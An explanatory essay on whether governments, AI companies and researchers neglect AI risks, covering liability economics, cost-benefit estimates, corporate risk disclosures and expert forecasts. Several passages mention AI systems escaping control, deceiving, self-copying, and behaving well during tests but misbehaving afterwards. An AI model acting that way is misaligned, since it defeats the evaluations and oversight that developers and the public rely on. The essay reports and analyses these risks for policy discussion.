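# Political incentives and the neglect of AI risks by states, firms and scientists

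## What it means to neglect an AI risk

An AI risk is a possible serious harm from building or using artificial intelligence. Some of these harms already affect individuals, such as a hiring program that marks down applicants of one race. Others are catastrophes that have not yet happened, such as a system that escapes its developers' control. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) gathered 1,725 entries from 74 earlier lists of AI risks and sorted most of them into 24 kinds. Critics often say that governments, AI companies and researchers neglect the gravest of these risks because they would lose votes, profit or standing by acting. Others reply that the people in charge sincerely doubt the risks, or that those who raise the alarm stand to gain from it.

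To neglect a risk is to do less about it than some stated standard requires, whatever the reason. Neglect is deliberate when someone fails to address a risk they believe is serious, or avoids learning about a risk, because acting on it would hurt their own interests. Inaction alone is not neglect in either sense. McConnell and ’t Hart (2019), in *Inaction and public policy*, see no reason in principle to value action above inaction, since a government may do well to wait for better evidence or until a conflict is ready to be resolved. So anyone who alleges neglect has to say what the actor should have done, and by whose standard.

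### Neglect by what standard?

The simplest way to judge neglect is to compare what an actor does about a risk with how serious it says the risk is. A company that calls a danger grave but does little about it falls short by its own standard, and others can judge this without settling how large the danger is. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, filed for a stock market listing on 26 October 2026. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company told investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". In CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, David Hsu of the Wharton School pointed to the tension between seeking investors' money for a race toward more autonomous AI and conceding in the same document that safety may not keep up.

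It is hard to know how much such a filing reveals about what a company believes. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* gives two reasons for caution. Every company that sells shares on Wall Street has to disclose its risks, and Anthropic's warning is conditional on developers building and running advanced systems without enough safeguards. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the same text and had the opposite worry, that Anthropic plays down the danger to sound like a normal company. Anthropic also presents the share sale as a step toward reducing the risks. If its leaders think that a careful company at the front makes everyone safer, then building fast is not neglect by their own standard, and a critic has to dispute that belief. Judging companies by their own standard is also perverse in one respect,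 because a company that never admits to a worry can't be faulted for neglecting it.

Written duties, whether in a law or a promise, are firmer. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, pledged in 2023 that over four years it would devote 20 per cent of the computing power it had already secured to the problem of keeping superintelligent AI in line with human intentions. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites that pledge and explains that outsiders would struggle to check one like it, because safety research is hard to tell apart from research that makes models more capable, and the same work can do both. Legal duties are few. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a study of what large companies publish about AI, found two aimed at the most advanced developers as of August 2026. The European Union requires companies that build general-purpose models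 with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents to its AI Office, and California requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to a state agency. The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems until December 2027 or later, so a company that ignores them today breaks no law. The weakness of judging companies by their legal duties is that an industry that can influence the rules can lower the standard.

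Economists prefer to compare costs with benefits. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the value that US policymakers place on a life, roughly $10 million. Avoiding a 1 per cent chance of death is then worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's economic output per head. Spread over two decades, that amount could justify spending 5 per cent of GDP a year, depending on how well the spending works. In most of the scenarios he models, spending at least 1 per cent a year is justified even if the welfare of future generations is given no weight. For comparison, Jones estimates that the United States gave up about 4 per cent of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to address a mortality risk of about 0.3 per cent.

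Growiec and Prettner (2025) calculate in *The Economics of p(doom)* that a planner who cared only about social welfare would pay at least 10 per cent of consumption every year to avoid the risk that AI ends humanity, even if that risk were as low as the AI scientist Yann LeCun estimates. Actual spending on AI safety is close to zero per cent of world GDP. But the 10 per cent figure assumes that the payment would guarantee the good outcome, and nobody knows how to do that.

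The result also depends on the probabilities one assumes. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) sets out one sceptical argument: AI can threaten humanity's existence only through human frailty, society already has good reasons to work on human frailty, and so it has little need to devote much to scenarios of superintelligence and AI takeover. The paper describes the last step as open to debate. Someone who accepts that step could consider the near-zero figure about right.

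### One skipped test, six explanations

Suppose a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable AI models, has finished a new model. In its safety framework, the published policy on which dangerous capabilities require which safeguards, the developer promised to test whether the model could guide an untrained person through making a dangerous virus. The test takes six weeks, and the developer releases the model without doing it. The developer has neglected the risk by the standard of its own promise, and it might have done so for at least six reasons.

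| Explanation | What happened inside the company | What would have led it to run the test |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Nobody on the release team knew about the promise or suspected the capability. | Somebody telling them |
| Incapacity | The team wanted the test but had no biologists and could find no laboratory to help. | Staff, money or a willing laboratory |
| Disagreement about facts | The team judged that the test predicts nothing, because a novice with good instructions would still fail at the bench. | Evidence that results track real misuse |
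| Disagreement about values | The team accepted a small risk and thought that six weeks' delay would cost patients and other users more. | A different weighing of the two, or a rule that removes the choice |
| Motivated belief | The team heard that a rival would launch in a month, and then came to think, sincerely, that the test was worthless. | No rival, or a test that took a day |
| Deliberate neglect | Managers thought the model might well fail, and skipped the test so that no failing result would exist. | A penalty larger than the cost of delay |

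All six look the same from outside, but they call for different remedies. A fine, for example, does not help a company that cannot find a laboratory. The hardest distinction to draw is between disagreement about facts and motivated belief, because in both cases the team means what it says and may even give the same argument in the same words. A disagreement, whether about facts or values, is honest if the team would have held the same view with no stake in it. The managers who kept a failing result from existing practised a kind of avoidance that the law calls wilful blindness.

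Real organisations also mix these reasons. An engineer may honestly doubt the test while the manager who signs the release is glad not to ask. McConnell and ’t Hart had similar trouble sorting government inaction into five types: calculated, ideological, imposed by powerful opponents, reluctant for lack of means, and inadvertent. "Calculated" inaction covers both the minister who waits for evidence and the minister who protects other goals, so the label does not separate prudence from deliberate neglect. They add that the type a case belongs to is often open to dispute.

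### Who decides, and what they stand to lose

Politicians and senior officials can win or lose office. Acting on a risk takes time and political capital, and McConnell and ’t Hart observe that governments are reluctant to spend that capital on anything outside their core promises or main constituencies. Voters who were worried about a risk would give them a reason to act on it.

Developers stand to gain or lose revenue and market position. Gan describes a company that divides one stock of chips among serving customers, building stronger models, and making those models safer. Chips used for safety bring in no revenue from customers and do not advance the company's lead. In his reference scenario, 5 per cent of the chips go to safety. Caution can also be profitable if customers pay for reliability or an accident would ruin the developer.

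Scientists depend on funding and on the regard of their colleagues, which can encourage them either to treat an AI risk as serious or to dismiss it. A researcher may lose standing in a department where concern about the risk seems alarmist, or lose a grant elsewhere for sounding relaxed.

An externality is a cost that falls on people other than those who make the decision. Much of the worry about AI incentives is about externalities, and *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence that experts see one here. It reports a Delphi study, in which panel members answer anonymously over several rounds and see each other's reasons between rounds. The 272 AI experts on the panel rated users and the affected public as highly or extremely vulnerable to nearly all of the 24 kinds of risk. They gave the most responsibility for addressing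 those risks to general-purpose developers and to governments, regulators and standards bodies, and they rated the developers as less exposed. A gap between exposure and responsibility is not sinister in itself. Airline passengers bear the risk of a badly built aircraft, but mandatory standards, enforcement and liability hold its engineers accountable. Saeri, Graham and colleagues argue that comparable arrangements for AI are at an early stage or absent.

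Two further terms describe how incentives might lead to neglect. Regulatory capture is a policy outcome against the public interest, brought about by industry influence. The term excludes failed lobbying and bad laws that nobody lobbied for. Race dynamics are the pressure on rivals to take more risk because the first to succeed gains most.

### What the largest companies acknowledge

There would be no neglect to explain if companies and governments were plainly dealing with the risks. *Unmitigated?*, by Saeri and colleagues, is the broadest check so far on companies. It covers the 100 largest listed companies in the world by market value in December 2025, plus 100 chosen at random from those ranked 101 to 1,000. Saeri and colleagues collected 539 public documents, including an annual report from every company, and searched them for passages about AI. A language model labelled each passage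 with any of 24 kinds of risk that the company acknowledged, and a human reviewer made the final decision for each company and risk. A statement counted as an acknowledgement if it recognised that the risk exists or is relevant, even if it described no response.

Even by that generous test, 32 of the 100 largest companies acknowledged no AI risk at all. For the largest 1,000 the estimate is 62 per cent, with a margin of about eight points either way. Discrimination came up most often, at 41 per cent of the top 100. The risks that the Delphi panel rated most severe fared unevenly:

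| Risk | Panel's average probability of catastrophe by 2030 | Top 100 companies acknowledging it |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities (such as deception or self-copying) | 21.5% | 4% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 35% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 0% |
| Competitive dynamics (an AI race) | 16.6% | 0% |
| False information | 12.8% | 16% |

The probabilities warrant caution because they are averages of personal judgements and count any financial loss above $100 billion as a "catastrophe". Forecasting tournaments with a stricter definition have produced figures between 0.01 and 0.35 per cent for the same date. The ranking of the risks matters more for the comparison. Across all the risks, Saeri and colleagues found no correlation between how severe the experts thought a risk was and how many companies mentioned it, although the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a modest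 link in either direction.

These disclosures suggest that companies free to choose which risks they report will include those that threaten their own finances and omit those that threaten everyone else, which would fit the externality explanation. Many of the omissions may have a simpler explanation, because about three quarters of the companies in the sample mainly use AI rather than build it. A mining company, for example, has little reason to discuss an AI race. The 13 developers of general-purpose AI in the top 100 are a fairer test. Eleven of them acknowledged discrimination and two acknowledged misalignment, meaning AI systems that act against human goals.

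Published statements are also a weak guide to what anyone does. A company may manage a risk without publicising it, or write well about a risk and do nothing. Of the top 100 companies, 71 reported some measure against AI risks but only 68 acknowledged a risk, so at least three reported measures without acknowledging any risk. The companies that matter most for catastrophic risk are largely missing, since OpenAI, Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek had no listed shares when the sample was drawn. The study also excludes the documentation that developers publish for individual models. Some of the organisations that fund the MIT group behind the study appear in its sample, though the study states that none of them influenced it.

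Many experts consider some AI risks serious that most large companies do not acknowledge in writing. It is much less certain that the companies' actions fall equally short of expert concern, and the counts are not evidence of motive.

### Three views of the gap

One view is that leaders, developers and scientists neglect serious AI risks because they would lose office, revenue or standing by acting, while other people would bear most of the harm. A second view is that they do little because they sincerely doubt that the risks are so large or that the proposed remedies would be worth adopting. A third is that people who warn of the risks or want regulation also have private interests, in funding, attention or rules that burden their rivals, so their alarm is not a neutral measure of what others neglect.

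One person can hold all three views, each about different people. The views differ on whether those in charge privately think the risks are serious, whether they would do more if it had no downside for them, and whether self-interest biases judgement mainly toward calm or just as often toward alarm. A more basic disagreement is about how much effort the risks deserve, because someone who thinks present efforts are about right sees no neglect to explain.

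## The view that incentives lead to neglect

Most people who blame incentives argue that even decent, well-informed people will do too little about AI risks, because their institutions reward them for other things. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) made an early version of this argument about companies in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*. They wrote that in a competitive market, even developers who want to take more care are "likely to be swept along by competitive pressures", since a developer that slows down gives an advantage to less scrupulous ones. They accept that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic "genuinely care about safety" but think this will make little difference.

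Hendrycks and colleagues draw their evidence from older industries. Ford designed the Pinto in only 25 months, while imports were taking a growing share of American car sales, and put the fuel tank near the rear bumper, where it could explode in a collision. Boeing, rushing to match Airbus, released an aircraft with a new stabilising system it had not tested properly, and two crashes killed 346 people. A pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, cut maintenance and training as its profits fell, and a gas leak there killed thousands in 1984. These cases make it believable that commercial pressure can lead firms to neglect safety, but they can't show how often it does, because Hendrycks and colleagues picked companies that ended in disaster and did not count those that faced similar pressure and stayed careful.

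### Harm to customers and harm to strangers

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, to which more than 100 experts contributed, is more cautious. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write that market dynamics "may create a mismatch between company incentives and socially optimal levels" of effort against AI risks. The mismatch comes from externalities. When someone uses an AI system to make sexual images of a person without their consent, the victim suffers psychological and social harm that is not included in the product's development costs. Companies have even less reason to invest in safety when the harm is spread across many people, delayed or hard to trace to its source.

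In *The Case for AI Liability*, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil (2025) thinks that the market corrects some of this neglect by itself, because a customer whom an AI system harms can demand compensation or switch to a competitor. But if a stranger's AI agent steals someone's savings through phishing, the victim was never a customer and so can't take their business elsewhere. Weil expects "systematic underinvestment in safety measures that protect third parties" unless the law intervenes.

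Honest mistakes can make this worse. Suppose several developers estimate the danger of releasing a similar model, and their estimates are right on average but vary. The developer with the lowest estimate is the most likely to release, so the least worried developer determines how much caution the public gets, even if no developer is biased. *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, by the philosophers Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, describes this "winner's curse" alongside the pressure on rivals to cut corners in a race.

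### The judgment-proof problem

The usual legal answer to externalities is to make companies pay for the harm they cause. That works only up to a point, even if courts make no mistakes.

Suppose a developer is worth $1 trillion and its product has a 1 per cent chance of causing $5 trillion of harm. Society's expected loss is $50 billion. The developer can lose at most its own value, so its expected loss is $10 billion. If a $20 billion precaution would remove the risk completely, society would gain more than the precaution costs, but the developer would be spending $20 billion to avoid an expected loss of $10 billion. A manager who looks after the shareholders would turn it down.

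In general, if the chance of the disaster is *p*, the harm is *H* and the company is worth *W*, then removing the risk is worth up to *p* × *H* to society, but only *p* times the smaller of *H* and *W* to the company. In the example, any such precaution that costs between $10 billion and $50 billion is worth its cost to society but not to the company. The company also has no financial reason to make a ruinous disaster less severe. A safeguard that cut the possible harm from $5 trillion to $2 trillion would be worth $30 billion to society and nothing to the shareholders, who lose everything either way.

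This is the judgment-proof problem, which the legal economist Steven Shavell analysed in the 1980s. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) summarises his conclusion that parties that cannot pay in full will disregard any liability beyond their assets, and applies the idea to companies that sell AI legal advice.

There is real-world evidence for the effect, though from outside AI. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) reports that studies of environmental damage show it strongly. One of them, Judson Boomhower's work on drilling, also found that compulsory insurance can improve outcomes. As a complication, Trout notes that a company that may go bankrupt gets a sort of discount on precautions, because in a bankruptcy the money it spent on them would have gone to the victims anyway. But for a company with a 1 per cent chance of ruin, the discount is only about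 1 per cent, so it hardly matters for rare catastrophes.

The larger the disaster, the more AI developers are judgment-proof. Trout asks whether they could survive a bill of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers would cover. On his figures from 2025, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon easily could, most start-ups could not, and OpenAI and Anthropic might have managed it by raising more money. He concludes that other distortions matter more at this scale, including the race for market share and the benefit rivals get from any safety research a company pays for. Even the four giants could not survive a bill of $5 trillion, because their market values were only in the low trillions on the same figures. The judgment-proof problem is therefore mainly a reason to expect neglect of the worst catastrophes, and only a weak reason to expect large developers to neglect everyday harms.

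### Why governments might do too little

A government may also fail to buy the precaution that the company refused, even though it has no shareholders and can tax the people it protects. One reason, which the economist Mancur Olson gave in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), is that small groups with a lot at stake organise themselves, while large groups whose members each have little at stake mostly don't.

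A safety rule that cost five developers $2 billion each and was worth $100 to each of 300 million citizens would bring $30 billion of benefits for $10 billion of costs. Each developer would have good reason to hire lobbyists against it, but a citizen would have little reason to spend a weekend reading the bill for $100, especially as she would get the money whether or not she helped. With a catastrophic risk, she would have far more at stake, possibly her life, but her own effort would still barely change the outcome, so she would still be tempted to leave the work to others.

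Short terms of office add to the problem. If a disaster has a 1 per cent chance of happening each year, a president who ignores it has a 96 per cent chance of finishing a four-year term before it happens. A president who pays for precautions has to justify the expense without being able to show that it saved anyone. The American judge Richard Posner made this kind of argument in his book *Catastrophe* (2004). In *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*, Nathan and Hyams (2021) credit him with a systematic account of why so little is done, covering both the psychology of unlikely disasters and the lack of a central authority in world politics. Voters could correct politicians' incentives by rewarding precaution.

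Governments face the same problem as companies, because many of the people a precaution protects live abroad or have not been born, and so can't vote for the government that pays for it. If the United States prevented a catastrophe that threatened everyone equally, only about 4 per cent of the people saved would be Americans. Shulman and Thornley consider a measure that costs $1 trillion and lowers the chance of a global catastrophe over a decade by 0.1 percentage points. By their cautious estimate, it is too expensive for the United States alone but worth buying for a group of countries that split the cost.

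The legal scholar Jonathan Wiener describes in *The Tragedy of the Uncommons* (2016) how people misperceive and mismanage catastrophes that are too rare to learn from. This problem would remain even if one government ruled everyone. In an ordinary tragedy of the commons, such as overfishing, people each gain by taking too much of a shared resource, but societies can learn from the damage and agree on limits. The public often worries more than experts about familiar dangers, but Wiener finds that it worries less than they do about these rare ones. He thinks the inability to learn from experience is a better argument for acting early than uncertainty is. But he also warns that precautions can address the wrong priority or create catastrophic risks of their own, so his argument doesn't support every proposed AI safety measure.

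Officials themselves have described governance as weak and slow to react. Between late 2019 and 2020, Nathan and Hyams interviewed 16 people who worked on AI or biotechnology policy in bodies such as the British government, the US Congress and the United Nations, or in civil society and business. Most doubted that existing policy could cope with a global catastrophe, and several thought it would take a disaster to improve it. One interviewee who wrote AI policy was unsure what the response to a big international AI crisis would be. The sample is small, old and drawn from the researchers' own contacts. The interviews are evidence that insiders saw a shortfall, but only weak evidence that incentives caused it.

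### How much ordinary cost-benefit analysis would justify

Shulman and Thornley argue that the US government spends far too little on preventing catastrophes, even by the standard it uses for road safety. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, and consider nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters together. They start from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years, which are 10 per cent for AI, 3 per cent for engineered pandemics and 5 per cent for full-scale nuclear war. Combined, these give a risk of about 17 per cent over the century and 1.85 per cent over a decade. The average American would then have about a 1 per cent chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

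They then propose a package of measures, including prototype vaccines, monitoring wastewater for new pathogens, arms control and AI safety research. They expect the package to cost less than $400 billion over the decade and to lower the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points.

| Step in the calculation | Result |
|---|---|
| An American's chance of dying if a catastrophe happens | At least 5 in 9 |
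| American lives saved on average by a reduction of 0.1 points | 181,500 |
| Value at $7 million a life, the Department of Transportation's lowest figure | $1.27 trillion |
| Value today, if the benefit arrives in ten years and loses 7 per cent a year | $646 billion |
| Part of that value that goes to Americans alive today | $517 billion |

So the package passes the test even if benefits to foreigners and future generations are ignored. Shulman and Thornley chose cautious numbers throughout. With the figures they find more realistic, the benefits are over 20 times the cost. If they are right, a government that served only its living citizens would already be doing much more. Incentives could explain why governments are not.

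The easiest premise to dispute is the size of the risk, especially for AI. Nobody can estimate the frequency of an event that has never happened, and Shulman and Thornley call their AI figures "the most speculative" of the three. They also admit that AI researchers gave quite different answers in an earlier survey when the questions changed slightly, and that the danger may be lower this decade than in later ones. Their claim that the package would reduce the risk by 0.1 points is also a judgement, which they say they lack the space to defend fully.

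Whether the spending is justified depends on how wrong the estimates are. Most of the package goes to pandemics, and at most $10 billion goes to AI safety and governance. At the same value per life, $10 billion is worth spending if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000. Ord's estimate of 10 per cent for the century comes to about 1 per cent for the decade. A sceptic who thinks the risk is a hundred times lower could still support the spending if it removed about a sixth of that risk. A sceptic who thinks the risk is a thousand times lower should oppose it, because eliminating the entire risk would be worth only about $7 billion.

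### Reputation, liability and insurance

Critics of the incentives view reply that companies already have strong reasons to be careful. A developer will lose customers if its model keeps embarrassing them. In the economic models that Trout reviews, a company's reputation can often make up for what buyers don't know about a product's safety, and companies selling near-identical products may even take too much care because they compete so hard on safety. But reputation works less well as competition increases, and it mostly protects customers. A major AI accident would also hurt the whole industry's reputation, so the company that caused it would bear only part of the damage.

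Liability goes further, because strangers can sue. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that American law already requires AI developers to take reasonable care not to injure people or damage their property. If researchers prompted a model to write a computer worm, and the worm escaped a badly secured test and damaged millions of machines, the company could have to pay. Courts also tend to treat a breach of industry safety standards as evidence of negligence, so a developer takes a legal risk if it skips precautions that others take.

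People are already using these laws. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* counted a dozen lawsuits against OpenAI in August 2026, with claims including wrongful death. The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that American courts are unlikely to impose strict liability, under which a company pays for harm even if it took reasonable care, as long as they see AI as socially useful. Victims would have to prove negligence, but Calo expects even negligence liability to push companies to test better, as it has in computer security.

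Weil thinks negligence law considers too little. When a driver hits a pedestrian, a court asks whether the driver was drunk or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the danger to other people. He expects courts to check similarly whether a developer used established safety techniques, but not whether it was reasonable to build such a system at all. Strict liability would make the developer weigh that question itself, and it also wouldn't require anyone to agree on the size of the risk in advance.

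However, no liability rule can make a company pay more than it has. Van der Merwe and colleagues concede this, and add that victims may struggle to prove which model harmed them and that some harms, such as election interference, are hard to frame as claims for damages. They favour regulation as the main tool, supported by liability.

Insurance might close part of the gap. An insurer that covered the full $5 trillion in the example would have to charge a premium of at least $50 billion. If it waived that premium for a developer that removed the risk, the $20 billion precaution would pay for itself. But no insurer could write such a policy. Existing policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts and failures of critical infrastructure, and a company has little reason to insure against debts it would never have to pay. In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) therefore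 recommends compulsory insurance on the model of nuclear power. (Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, but the company did not fund his 2025 article.) Insurance can also increase risk, since an insured company has less reason to avoid losses, and insurers have sometimes set prices too low to win customers.

The critics' other reply is that an incentive to neglect a risk does not show that anyone neglected it. The managers in the example might buy the $20 billion precaution anyway, because they care about strangers or because they and their families would be among the victims. According to Bengio and colleagues, 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, mostly without being legally required to, although there is little evidence yet on how well such voluntary measures work over time. The incentives argument suggests where to look for neglect, which should be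 worst for rare, enormous harms to strangers and mildest for everyday harms to paying customers. Showing that a particular company or government neglected a risk because of its incentives also requires evidence of what its leaders believed about the risk, and of whether they would have acted if doing so had required little sacrifice.

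## The view that inaction reflects honest disagreement

Some people think much of the inaction on AI risks reflects honest disagreement. In their view, those in charge doubt the danger, expect the proposed remedies to do harm, or care more about something else. For example, a legislator who thinks an AI catastrophe is a thousand times less likely than Toby Ord does has no good reason to vote for a $10 billion AI safety programme. She would vote the same way if she had no donors to please and no election to fight.

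### AI as a normal technology

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a detailed case for doubt in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). Electricity and the internet were "normal" technologies in their sense, and both transformed economies over decades while people stayed in control of them. They expect the same of AI and think society can stay in charge without drastic laws or technical breakthroughs.

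Their forecast of slow change depends on distinguishing the stages between a discovery and its effects. Researchers invent new methods, such as large language models. Companies turn the methods into products, people and firms decide whether to use them, and workplaces and laws change to make room for them. A sudden advance in methods doesn't produce a sudden change in workplaces and laws. Electricity did little for measured productivity for almost 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganise their workers to benefit from it. Change is slower still where mistakes are dangerous. Epic, a maker of hospital software, built a tool to predict sepsis that did well in the company's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis.

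Narayanan and Kapoor also disagree with worried researchers about how to prevent a loss of control. Those researchers tend to assume that very capable AI systems will gain power, so they concentrate on giving the systems goals that match human ones. Narayanan and Kapoor would instead keep capable systems from gaining power. They would audit a system before using it, give it access only to the data and tools its job requires, and install circuit breakers that halt it when it crosses a safety threshold. They expect businesses to want such controls anyway, because poorly controlled AI makes too many costly errors.

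They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could establish whether it is. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either on course to hit or it wasn't, and further measurements resolved the question. A forecast that nuclear war has a 10 per cent chance of breaking out within a decade is different, because more observation is unlikely to settle it.

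In one thought experiment, an AI with the goal of making paperclips seizes the world's resources to make more of them. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that a system so literal-minded would fail much earlier. If its owner sent it to buy paperclips as fast as possible, it might ignore traffic laws or try to steal the paperclips, and the owner would shut it down long before trusting it with anything important. This answer works less well against a system that behaves during tests and misbehaves later. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models had already shown some deception by 2025, but they regard it as an engineering problem that testers can tackle with the help of AI. Someone who expects the testers to fail has little reason to accept the rest of the argument.

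They also describe their account as the median outcome and attach no probabilities to it. Much of the worry about AI concerns outcomes far from the median. Even a reader who accepts their forecast has to decide how much to spend on the chance that it is wrong, just as homeowners buy fire insurance even though their houses will most likely never burn down.

The journalist Derek Thompson agreed that AI was affecting the American economy slowly, since growth was average and unemployment was below 5 per cent. But he thought that AI's risks were abnormal, because models acquire dangerous abilities that even their developers don't foresee. In their reply, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan concede that an attacker doesn't have to wait for any organisation to adopt AI. Their optimism about misuse therefore depends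 on whether a new capability helps defenders more than attackers. As a precedent, they cite software that finds security flaws, which has been better at this than people for years. Although anyone can download it for free, it became a core tool for defenders. They still expect a rough transition, with schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk.

### What early action can cost

Someone can take a risk seriously and still oppose the remedies. Above all, Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to reject nonproliferation, which means limiting how many people can obtain powerful AI. A government might do this by requiring licences to build it or by banning open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread and the cost keeps falling, so enforcement would have to become increasingly intrusive.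 With fewer models in use, one flaw could also expose many products at once, as when computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Outside researchers would lose the deep access to models that they need for safety research.

If superintelligent AI is coming, restricting it to a few closely watched developers may be necessary, but if AI is a normal technology, the same restrictions concentrate power and make its risks worse. A government that declines to license AI models may therefore be making a good-faith choice about which risk to accept.

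Narayanan and Kapoor also reject the kind of cost-benefit analysis that supports large spending on catastrophic risk. An insurer can count past car accidents and a poker player can calculate from the rules of the game, but nobody has a comparable basis for estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe. This does not by itself justify doing nothing, because a government that refuses to estimate the risk still has to set a budget, and spending nothing makes sense only if the risk is small or the spending wouldn't work. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves want policies that help whichever side is right, above all "resilience", the capacity to limit and recover from harm wherever it comes from.

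Early restrictions have sometimes gone wrong. Kapoor and Narayanan recall that after the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making information on the internet. The US government also tried to restrict encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Court rulings and executive action eventually undid those restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. Nuclear nonproliferation is a less one-sided case. It has taken decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, but it was partly enforceable because the weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to get. Kapoor and Narayanan see no such bottleneck for AI.

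Waiting also has risks. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) point out in *AI Risk Skepticism* that safety methods may take longer to develop than the AI systems that need them. They compare delay to buying a fire extinguisher once the house is burning.

The case against early restrictions also doesn't justify all inaction. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to require transparency from developers, collect reports of accidents, protect whistleblowers and fund research on risks. In May 2026, they wrote that the US federal government had yet to take concrete action even on transparency, audits and legal protection for safety researchers, which people on both sides of the debate about superintelligence support. That debate can't explain the inaction. They blame the government's lack of capacity, because resilience requires many agencies to cooperate and decades of accumulated vetoes and procedures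 have made that hard. By their standard, then, the government is neglecting AI risks. The law review site Jotwell adds that their argument against early restrictions does not extend to laws against present harms such as deepfakes.

### Facts and values

Some of the disagreement is about facts. People differ on how soon AI will far exceed human abilities, whether developers will be able to control it, and how quickly society will adapt to new dangers. Better evidence could in principle settle these questions, though perhaps not in time.

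People can also agree on every fact and still disagree about what to do, and more research on AI would not resolve such a disagreement. Suppose two officials both believe that a licensing law would reduce the chance of human extinction this century by one in 10,000 and delay new medicines by a year. One of them counts everyone who might live in later centuries, so she thinks the law is well worth the delay. The other gives most weight to patients who are ill now and votes against the law.

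People also disagree about how far the state may restrict liberty. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. In their experience, this principle motivated many of the scholars who opposed California's AI safety bill in 2024, although some of the bill's other opponents were companies protecting their interests. Someone who holds this principle might accept that the risk is real but still think the government has not justified its powers to people who doubt the risk.

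Facts and values are especially hard to separate when someone asks for stronger evidence before acting. How much evidence is enough depends on whether it would be worse to restrict a harmless technology or to leave a dangerous one alone. Two regulators can therefore interpret a study the same way and still disagree about whether it justifies a law.

In the Delphi study of 272 experts, Saeri and colleagues judged that disagreements over who is exposed to AI risks were largely about facts, while disagreements over who is responsible were largely about values. For example, experts disagreed about how much responsibility companies that supply data and computing power should bear for harm caused by other people's AI systems. The answer depends on where one thinks liability should fall in a chain of suppliers.

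### How far experts disagree

Saeri and colleagues surveyed the panel in September, October and November 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts completed all three rounds. For each risk within their expertise, panellists divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once assuming the world carries on as usual and once assuming companies and governments take cost-effective precautions.

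The five risks that the panel rated most severe, from dangerous capabilities to false information, averaged between 3.44 and 3.49 out of 5, too close to support a firm ranking. When all the experts could name their three greatest concerns from the full list of 24, only 26.8 per cent chose weapons and cyberattacks, the most popular choice.

Most of the experts put the typical harm near the middle of the scale, but they differed sharply over the chance of catastrophe. They disagreed more about risks with no historical record, such as misalignment and the concentration of power, than about those with one, such as cybercrime. On average, though, they expected precautions to help with every risk. With precautions, their average estimate of the probability of a catastrophe by 2030 fell from 21.5 to 12 per cent for dangerous capabilities and from 16.6 to 7 per cent for competitive dynamics. The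 panel may have been more worried than AI experts in general, because people who volunteer for a survey about AI risks tend to be concerned about them.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records of predicting events. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, it asked them how likely AI was to cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a median estimate of 62 per cent among the experts and 70 per cent among the superforecasters. Such an event would be serious but far short of human extinction, so people who agree on its likelihood may still disagree completely about the worst risks.

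In another round, published in June 2026, the institute asked when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive, if it arrived before 2100. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) gives 2050 as the experts' median answer. AGI would count as having arrived once most of the panel agreed that it existed, so the panel was also predicting its own members' opinions. Participants also rated how much AI will change the world on a separate scale. After a year of rapid progress in AI, 74 per cent stayed within one point of their answer from the first round in 2025, while 15 per cent moved up by more than a point and 11 per cent moved down by more than a point.

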